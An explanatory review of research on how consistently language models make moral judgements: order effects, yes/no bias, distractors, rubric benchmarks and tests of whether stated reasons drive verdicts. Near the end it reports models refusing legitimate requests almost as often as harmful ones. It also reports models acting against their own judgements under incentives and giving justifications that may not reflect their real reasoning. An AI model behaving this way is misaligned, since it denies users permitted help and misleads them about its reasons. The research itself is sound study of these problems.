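The mixture test allows almost no error, which partly explains its low pass rate. If a model always picks x over y and y over z, every ranking it uses must put x above z, so it fails if it picks x over z only 95 per cent of the time. Some sets failed this test even though they decisively fitted one ranking.

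If a coin toss decided the majority in each of the 21 pairs, there would be 2²¹, or 2,097,152, equally likely patterns. Only 7!, or 5,040, of them are rankings, about 0.24 per cent, so we would expect no rankings among 60 random sets. The models produced 36, so their choices have a great deal of structure, even though the other 24 sets each contain at least one cycle.

### Swapping the two options

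Structure in a model's choices need not be moral. If a list always shows seven wrongs in the same sequence, a model that answers "1" every time produces a perfect ranking, and reversing the sequence reverses the ranking. Gemini came close to this on the group that includes the squirrel. In one presentation order, it ranked violations of physical care and sanctity as the two worst, and violations of authority and loyalty as the two least bad. In the other order, the two pairs changed places.

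Each of the five models judged six groups of stories, so there are 30 comparisons between presentation orders. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of them. In 8, it changed whether the choices fitted a single ranking. The 26 include both small and large changes. On one group, for example, GPT-5.2 only swapped two neighbouring principles.

Two of the four stable comparisons are not reassuring, because they are cycles. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both failed to rank the same three wrongs, whichever option came first: interrupting a mayor's speech, telling a woman that she looks like her bulldog, and publicly vowing, as a former general, never to buy American products.

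People's moral judgements also change with the order and wording of questions. Wasson and colleagues did not test people on their pairs, and they consider it unsettled whether these effects are larger in language models. They cite an earlier experiment in which people's moral choices were transitive under suitable probability models, but the results are not directly comparable because each person's probabilities had to be estimated from repeated answers.

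### How averaging can create a ranking

Researchers often average a model's answers before analysing them. This can produce a ranking from choices that had none, as in this invented example:

| | x judged worse than y | y judged worse than z | x judged worse than z | Majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 20% | cycle |
| Set 2 | 30% | 30% | 90% | cycle |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 55% | x, then y, then z |

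When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. Gemini's average fitted a mixture even though none of its individual sets did. All four models ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad, as did most people in the earlier human experiment. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matches none of the 12 individual sets. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking appears twice in the set-by-set results, in both presentations of one group, although Wasson and colleagues say that it matches none of the sets.

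The agreement about care and loyalty may also be partly due to the stories. People had rated the physical-care violation as more serious than the loyalty violation in every group, so a model that responded only to severity would tend to rank them the same way.

Averaging a model's answers over both orders of a question's options is easier to defend than averaging over different stories, because it can cancel a preference for the first or last option. The average may reveal a real but weak tendency. But it does not predict the answer a user will get, since the user asks the question in only one order.

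### Yes, no and doing nothing

Yes/no questions have their own problems. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes a first study with 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans.

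The main finding was that the models had a stronger omission bias than people, that is, a stronger preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. Four models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it did not.

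The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. The researchers asked whether someone was in the wrong for doing something, and then whether they would be in the wrong for not doing it. The average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. Cheung and colleagues suspect that the companies introduced this bias when they trained the models further to behave well as chatbots.

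*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The first question asks whether you will have the friend kill it. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and you are asked whether you will stop them. Answering "no" to both means the deer lives in one case and dies in the other, so the answers don't reflect a settled view on whether it should be killed.

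Eight models gave this double "no" in between 6 and 55 per cent of pairs, and larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. These rates overstate the problem for ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers selected cases that divided five AI personas, each following a different moral theory. The average was 30 per cent on the selected cases and 17 per cent on a random sample. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of double "no" but was still inconsistent, answering "yes" to both questions in 23 per cent of pairs.

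When a model answers "no", it may be rejecting the proposal, or it may be biased towards the word "no" or the last answer listed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these influences in ten recent models by varying each one independently. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, had the largest apparent bias. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, its bias towards "no" was 0.91 when "yes" was listed first and 0.49 when "no" was. The average, 0.70, is the bias towards the word, and half the difference, 0.21, is the bias towards the last position.

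GPT-5.6-Luna would have passed this check, since its answers showed almost no pull towards "yes" or "no". But when Huang replaced those words with neutral labels such as A and B, the model tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether approving of an act or opposing it, with a pull of 0.42. In general, these biases were largest on dilemmas where a model's answers were almost evenly split and disappeared where they strongly favoured one side.

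Huang also found a way to avoid the distortions that yes/no questions can cause. Models stated a decision in their own words, and a second model recorded which side they had taken. The results agreed closely with separate ratings of how acceptable each act was, with a typical correlation of 0.87. This is good evidence that the models have fairly stable leanings on these familiar dilemmas. Labels can distort answers too. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

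### Picnics and bad smells

Psychologists have reported that people are more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics dispute the experiments. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for similar effects in four models. They placed short stories on subjects such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell before unrelated moral questions.

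Unpleasant stories generally made models less likely to choose the act that followed a moral rule. The largest drop was in Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. In cases with a clearly preferable act, its probability of choosing that act was, on average, more than 30 percentage points lower with an unpleasant story than with no story. But pleasant and neutral stories also lowered this probability. When unpleasant stories were compared with neutral ones, the largest average drop for any model was a little over 10 points, so most of Llama's drop came from adding any story, not from the unpleasant mood.

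GPT-4.1, the only large model in the experiment, was much steadier. The stories did not significantly change its verdicts on everyday acts or on disputes from an online advice forum, though unpleasant stories did affect its choices in the clear cases. Shaw and colleagues did not run the same test on people, so their results cannot show whether people or models are more distractible.

A change in context can also be morally relevant. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, altered dilemmas by stating the benefits of breaking a rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims relatives. Most of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, willingness rose by 12 points when the victims were relatives, about 11 when their suffering was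 described vividly, and 8 when the benefits were stated, but most models responded most strongly to stated benefits. Such a shift is inconsistent only if the added detail should make no difference, and many people think family ties should make a difference.

### Reasons that do not match the choice

A model can choose consistently and still give reasons that do not support its choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected over 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. They had other models grade each response by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles.

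The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the models' responses, compared with about 20 per cent of people's. The models' justifications usually matched their choices, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models regularly cited universal principles while choosing acts that the researchers associated with lower stages. This mismatch was greatest in mid-sized models such as Llama 4 Scout and smallest in large models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1.

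Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give, and people at the same stage can defend opposite choices. In his best-known dilemma, someone could appeal to universal principles to justify stealing a drug for a dying spouse or to condemn it. A mismatch between the stage of a model's reasons and its choice is therefore limited evidence of incoherence. A better test would check whether the principle a model states implies the act it chooses.

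*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) more directly compares a model's moral judgement of an act with what the model does when an incentive favours acting against that judgement. Two models acted against their judgements under this pressure. Asking them to think about what was at stake before acting brought their choices closer to their judgements, and had a larger effect than an equally long task with no moral content. For one of them, OLMo-3, naming the relevant norm alone produced about a third of the improvement.

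### When a model deliberates first

Wasson and colleagues had to switch reasoning off because their method reads the probabilities of the reply's first token. Their results therefore can't support conclusions about models that work through a problem before answering. Earlier research has also found that the first token can differ from the answer a model goes on to write. The team could not test Anthropic's Claude models because Anthropic does not make token probabilities available.

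Deliberation does reduce several of the other failures. In Huang's tests, it cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent yes/no bias by 0.70, and with maximum reasoning every measured bias in Claude Opus 5 was small. But maximum reasoning did not help equally everywhere. It nearly removed Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias toward the last answer but not its bias toward a particular word. GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed fell from 0.42 to 0.22, which is still substantial.

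*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave five models 100 scenarios with reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on changed between 1 and 9 per cent of each model's verdicts. It changed the moral theory that the model named as its basis in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios, so the stated rationale was less stable than the verdict. Some inconsistencies were less frequent with reasoning on. For example, when only details such as a person's race or religion changed, DeepSeek V3.1 gave different verdicts in 3 of 10 scenarios with reasoning off and in 1 of 10 with it on.

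With reasoning on or off, every model gave the same verdict to both versions of at least 9 out of 10 scenarios that had ordinary changes in wording. Two models that were consistent on all 10 with reasoning off were consistent on only 9 with it on. Some models reasoned very little even with reasoning on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of only 33 tokens to reason, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639.

Models' answers to harder dilemmas still depend on wording, even when the models are built to reason. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked four models about the trolley problem in four ways. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, approved of diverting the trolley 14 per cent of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and 99 per cent of the time when asked whether doing so was morally permissible. Most of the difference came from refusals and evasive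 answers. The reasoning models o3 and o3-mini approved at least 86 per cent of the time under every wording.

The models' answers were much less stable on the footbridge version, in which saving five people means pushing someone to their death. When the question only named the dilemma, o3-mini approved of pushing 2 per cent of the time and usually refused to answer. When the question described the dilemma in full, o3-mini approved 71 per cent of the time. For o3, the figure rose from 5 to 43 per cent.

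Asking a model to weigh moral principles first can also make it overcorrect. Lee and colleagues found that such instructions reduced omission bias and made answers more consistent overall, but some of the reduction came with a shift towards recommending action in both versions of a dilemma. In Sauter and Schirmer's experiment, turning reasoning on only marginally changed how models responded to context.

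Researchers don't yet know whether deliberation would remove the cycles in models' rankings of wrongs. They could find out by letting a model reason about each pair many times and counting its final answers, though this would take far more computation than reading one token. They would also need to let the model answer that neither wrong is worse, so that a forced choice between incommensurable values isn't mistaken for a contradiction.

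## Do models respond to the right reasons?

A model could rank wrongs without cycles and still respond to the wrong features of a case. Suppose a model recommends that a carer accept the antibiotic patient's refusal only because "religious" tends to go with "accept" in its training text. Its answer agrees with that of the MedEthEx ethicists, but the model would give the same answer if the patient were delirious.

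In a 2026 *Nature* paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving those answers because of the considerations that make them acceptable. The terms adapt the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between knowing a language and using that knowledge in speech. According to UAB, the American university where one of the authors works, we need to know whether models are morally competent before anyone relies on one to allocate organ transplants.

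*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three difficulties that Haas and colleagues raise. The first, the "facsimile problem", is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. The second, "moral multidimensionality", is that many considerations interact in a single case, including non-moral and irrelevant ones, so it is hard to tell which ones a model responded to. The third, "LLM pluralism", is that one model can argue from several incompatible moral standpoints, so a good answer from one standpoint is little evidence that the model has a stable view.

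According to the review, current language models lack competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Most tests check only whether the right considerations guide a model's answers.

### Finding what matters in a case

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can pick out the relevant facts for themselves. Ordinary people and six models from 2024 and early 2025 read short cases. For each case, they listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each one mattered, reached a conclusion and identified what other information would help. The researchers chose the best human answer to each case, and nearly 600 raters compared answers in pairs.

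The researchers used these comparisons to estimate a score for each model, with the human answers set at zero. The formula that gave the chance of swerving in the Moral Machine model also converts each model's score into the chance that a rater prefers that model's answer to the human one.

The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. No model did significantly worse than people on any question, and four did significantly better at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o scored highest on that question, at 0.33, which means its answer had a 58 per cent chance of beating the human one.

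For the second experiment, the researchers adapted 12 cases from unpublished narratives, removing morally loaded language and leaving the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of features had a 41 per cent chance of beating the human list, down from 53 per cent in the first experiment. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than people, while the other three did about as well. All six still matched people at giving reasons for the features they had listed and at drawing conclusions.

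Kilov and colleagues conclude that cases that pick out the relevant features in advance make models look better than they are. Models may also have seen the published cases in training. The two sets of cases differed in several ways, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of irrelevant detail. Professional philosophers took part in the second experiment and did no better than the public. Moral expertise may make little difference in such cases, or the raters, who were not experts, may not have recognised it.

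Seth Lazar, a co-author of the study, has since reported a different result from a larger test in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026). Models listed the relevant features of 1,000 cases, then did so again after researchers added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat transcript or other distractions. The two lists largely agreed, and Lazar thinks moral sensitivity in short texts may be basically solved. This design better isolates the effect of noise because it compares two versions of the same case. But it measures whether a model's list is stable, so a model that overlooked the same important fact both times would do well. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy, although distractions badly confused one very small model.

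Even a noisy case is a text that somebody wrote to present a moral problem. A system working in a hospital would have to notice the problem among thousands of routine records. Lazar's group has begun to test something closer to this with 190 first-person video clips, but does not yet have human results for comparison.

### Reasonable answers instead of correct ones

Most tests of moral competence compare a model's verdicts with a reference answer. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers and found such comparisons in 52. Only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable, and only 3 tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

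Snoswell and colleagues argue that, except in extreme cases, testers have no single correct answer to use. Reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so a tester who wants one answer must combine their judgements somehow. Different methods give different results, and the combined judgements can be inconsistent even if every individual is consistent. Suppose three carers each think that they should accept a refusal only if the patient is competent and a competent refusal is final:

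| | Is the patient competent? | Is a competent refusal final? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Carer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Carer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A benchmark that used the majority's verdict would mark "accept" as wrong. One that used the majority's reasons would mark it as right.

Snoswell and colleagues propose holding models to the standard of reasonableness that people in a pluralistic society expect of one another, an idea they take from John Rawls. A reasonable agent gives verdicts within an acceptable range and can justify them with adequate reasons. It treats morally similar situations alike, and its mistakes are reasonable ones. People can then predict its behaviour and cooperate with it even if they disagree with its views.

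A moral realist could accept this argument, because moral questions can have correct answers even if testers don't agree on them. It is harder to settle who sets the range of acceptable answers. Lazar describes reasonable answers as socially acceptable and well reasoned. Many past societies would have accepted a defence of slavery, so the requirement that answers be well reasoned has to exclude it. To apply that requirement, testers need a view about which reasons are good.

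If we do not assume that a dilemma has a single correct answer, a model can still fail by leaving out relevant considerations. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) found that models' judgments match people's when most people agree, but do not capture the range of opinion when people are divided. The models also drew on a narrower set of values than people did. A model can give reasonable advice without reflecting every opinion, but someone who consults it about a divisive choice may never hear a consideration that many people would have raised.

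### Marking the reasoning

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to assess reasoning without requiring a particular verdict. Earlier attempts were narrower. For example, Galatolo and colleagues (2025), who studied language models as moral assistants, trained a classifier to assess deductive and abductive reasoning in rationales a few sentences long. Deductive reasoning draws out what follows from premises, and abductive reasoning looks for the best explanation.

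MoReBench contains 1,000 dilemmas. In 59 per cent of them the model advises a person, and in the rest it must act by itself. For each dilemma, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed it. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total, each weighted from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). A response earns a criterion's weight by meeting a positive criterion or by avoiding a negative one, and its score is the share of the total weight it earns.

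Suppose a rubric for the antibiotic case had only three criteria: considering whether the patient understands the danger (+3), considering whether anyone has pressured the patient (+2), and recommending treatment by force (−3). A response that discussed understanding but ignored pressure would earn 3 points, plus 3 more for not recommending force, for a total of 6 out of 8, or 75 per cent. A real rubric has far more positive criteria, so avoiding bad advice earns a smaller share of the points.

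Chiu and colleagues mainly scored thinking traces, the text that a reasoning model produces before its final answer. They used a language model to do the scoring, and it agreed fairly well with human experts. Its lowest agreement score for any group of responses was 76, where 100 is perfect agreement.

On average, the traces of 14 models satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice. They satisfied about half of the criteria for identifying considerations, reasoning clearly and giving useful help, and 48 per cent of the criteria for explaining how considerations bear on one another. The scores were almost unrelated to the models' results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Larger models often scored lower than smaller ones from the same family, perhaps because smaller models write out more of their reasoning and so mention more points that earn credit under the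 rubrics.

The researchers also checked whether the rubrics favoured one side. Two groups of experts wrote essays of about 500 words defending opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. Their best essays scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. This supports the claim that the benchmark does not reward a particular verdict. However, the experts' low scores make the models' scores harder to interpret, because even the best expert essays fell far short of the maximum score of 1.

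### The same task for people and models

Zhu and Lazar replied in June 2026 that MoReBench had set people and models different tasks. The experts had listed everything a good analysis might include, while the models had written a single analysis. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics too, using the experts' instructions. The marking model then checked each human criterion in 100 dilemmas to see whether the model-written rubric made the same underlying point.

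| Model | Score of its written analysis | Human criteria captured by its rubric (weighted, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models have learned most of the considerations that experts list, even if their analyses omit many of them. This is a fair correction, because an adviser who omits a minor point may still know it.

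The results for the last four models, which are much smaller, suggest another explanation. The three leading models captured only about 3 points more than the small ones on average, although their written analyses scored about 15 points higher. Llama 3.1 8B even captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either small models are nearly as good as large ones at finding moral considerations, or the measure is too lenient to show the difference.

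The length of the models' rubrics may partly explain their capture scores. In one sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per rubric and the experts about 23, and the capture score does not penalise long lists. General criteria, such as considering the consequences for everyone affected, could also match many human ones. Comparing each model's rubric with the experts' rubric for an unrelated dilemma would test this. If the model's rubric still captured 60 per cent of the experts' criteria, most of the original result would come from points that fit almost any case.

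Zhu and Lazar also looked for points that only one side made, choosing 100 dilemmas that favoured the experts. Across 11 models, 5,748 points appeared only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 only in the experts'. One dilemma was about whether to write a feature on a band whose singer faces misconduct allegations. Only GPT-5.4's rubric included the point that the journalist's devotion to the band might bias them, while only the expert's included the point that another journalist might write the feature anyway. But about 80 per cent of the models' surplus came from points about practical wisdom, framing the problem and acknowledging uncertainty. The experts made slightly more unique points about consequences, 917 against 878. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the models' extra points may not count as moral considerations.

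### Rewriting the experts' criteria

The benchmark's instructions required the experts to write criteria that most good responses would meet, rather than ones tied to a single line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged 44 per cent of the 11,450 public criteria as breaking this rule and proposed new versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. One original criterion required a response to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version requires it to address the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the user's reasons for hesitating.

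With the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were too narrow, so the low scores were partly the benchmark's fault. However, broader criteria are easier to meet. Five models that Zhu and Lazar examined more closely each met at least 94 per cent of the rewritten criteria, and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, had a total score of 89.0, just above Gemini 3.1 Pro. When nearly every model does well on a test, the results can show that they all meet a basic standard, but provide little evidence about which of them reason better.

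Neither result settles whether models weigh considerations well. Two analyses of the antibiotic case could both mention the patient's beliefs, the likely death and the value of autonomy, explain how these conflict, and then recommend opposite acts. Both may get the same score on a rubric that is neutral between verdicts, and MoReBench is designed to allow this. To test weighing, a researcher could keep the same considerations but change their strength, for example by replacing the likely death with a week of mild symptoms. A model that had favoured treatment because of the danger should then become less inclined to recommend it. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the rubric method cannot assess whether a recommendation follows from the weighing.

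### Coherence before content

In September 2026, Libert and colleagues proposed testing for four structural conditions before comparing a model's answers with anyone else's. They put nine models in three scenarios. In one, a model monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak but has instructions not to intervene before a legal review.

*Verdict stability* requires the model to act equally often when only the wording changes. *Monotonicity* requires its rate of intervening to move in one direction, or stay the same, as the leak becomes more dangerous. *Decisiveness* requires it to act much the same way each time it faces the same situation. If p is the rate of intervening at one level of danger, decisiveness at that level is 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when the model intervenes half the time and 0.64 when it intervenes 90 per cent of the time. *Pareto viability* requires it to choose an option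 that everyone affected prefers and every relevant authority permits, as when a manager approves the intervention.

The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the scores on the four conditions, so a zero on any condition makes the overall score zero. Each scenario had five wordings and five levels of seriousness, and each model faced 10,500 trials. No model satisfied all four conditions in all three scenarios. Changing only the wording shifted one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates by 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models had at least one rate shift by more than 50 points. Success in one scenario did not carry over to the others. For example, Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 on the leak but 0.36 when a customer asked about a financial company's use of data.

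A verdict that reverses with the wording cannot depend only on the morally relevant facts, so these failures count against competence whatever the correct answer is. However, the scenarios were few and scripted, and a model might behave differently when working through a real task. Passing would also be weaker evidence of competence than failing is of its absence. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that the easiest way for a model to score well may be to hold a firm preference, so the evaluation could reward rigid rules over sensitivity to context.

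Decisiveness is the most debatable condition. In research reported by Harvard's Ash Center, models described tragic trade-offs as difficult but almost always resolved them the same way. In earlier studies, people who were truly undecided chose roughly at random. Those people would score lower on Libert and colleagues' measure, although choosing at random may be reasonable when neither option is better. Uniform choices alone do not justify the Ash Center researchers' charge that the models are "shedding crocodile tears", because a judge can find a case hard and still reach the same decision every time.

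### Did the reason produce the verdict?

A model can write a good justification that played no part in producing its verdict. None of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey tested whether models' verdicts were based on their justifications. Baum and colleagues' agent avoids this problem because the rules it states are the ones it uses to rule out options. There is no such guarantee for a language model, because its stated reason is more text from the network that produced the verdict.

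Reading a model's thinking trace does not settle whether it responds to the right reasons. Chiu and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.47 between the quality of models' traces and the quality of their final answers, after adjusting for length, but with so few models it could be due to chance. Without the adjustment, the correlation was 0.21. Even a strong correlation would show only that models with good traces tend to give good answers. For closed models such as GPT-5, the available traces are also usually summaries of the original reasoning.

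Better evidence would come from changing the reason and checking whether the verdict changes. Suppose a model recommends accepting refusals of treatment "because the patient is competent". A researcher could take 100 such cases and make each patient delirious, leaving everything else the same, then separately make an equally long edit to an irrelevant detail, such as the day of the week. If the first edit changed the verdict in 90 cases and the second in 3, the verdict probably depended on competence. If they changed it in 12 and 10, the model probably supplied the reason after reaching the verdict. But a verdict can have two sufficient reasons, so the researcher should remove the other likely reasons as well before drawing this conclusion.

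Lazar describes an experiment with a similar logic, in which people asked models for help getting around rules. Some of the rules were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and in other cases the model had good grounds to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions, so their refusals can have depended little on whether a rule deserved obedience. Grok was equally undiscriminating but tended to help, even with many harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better. Lazar attributes the failures to how companies train their models, not to a lack of ability.

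A stated reason should also predict what the model does in other cases. Snoswell and colleagues argue that justifications are valuable only if they express considerations the agent would treat as equally binding in similar situations. To test this, one group of people could read a model's past verdicts with its reasons, while another group reads only the verdicts. If the first group predicted the model's verdicts on new cases no better than the second, the reasons would have added nothing. Lazar also regards coherence across cases as a check on justifications that a model makes up for a single case.

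Researchers could also edit a model's written reasoning before it gives its final answer, replacing "the patient understands the risk" with "the patient does not understand the risk", and see whether the verdict changes accordingly. Where the reasoning is not written down, they could steer the model's activations instead. A model may detect and correct an edited sentence, and a steered direction may represent more than one concept, so agreement between the two methods would be more convincing than either result alone.

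A model could pass all these tests with a bad reason. For example, it might recommend overriding religious patients' refusals because it gave their wishes less weight, and say so. Its verdicts would then change when the patient's religion changed, and people who read its reasons could predict its verdicts. The tests would confirm that the model had stated its real reason, but the carer would still have to reject its advice.
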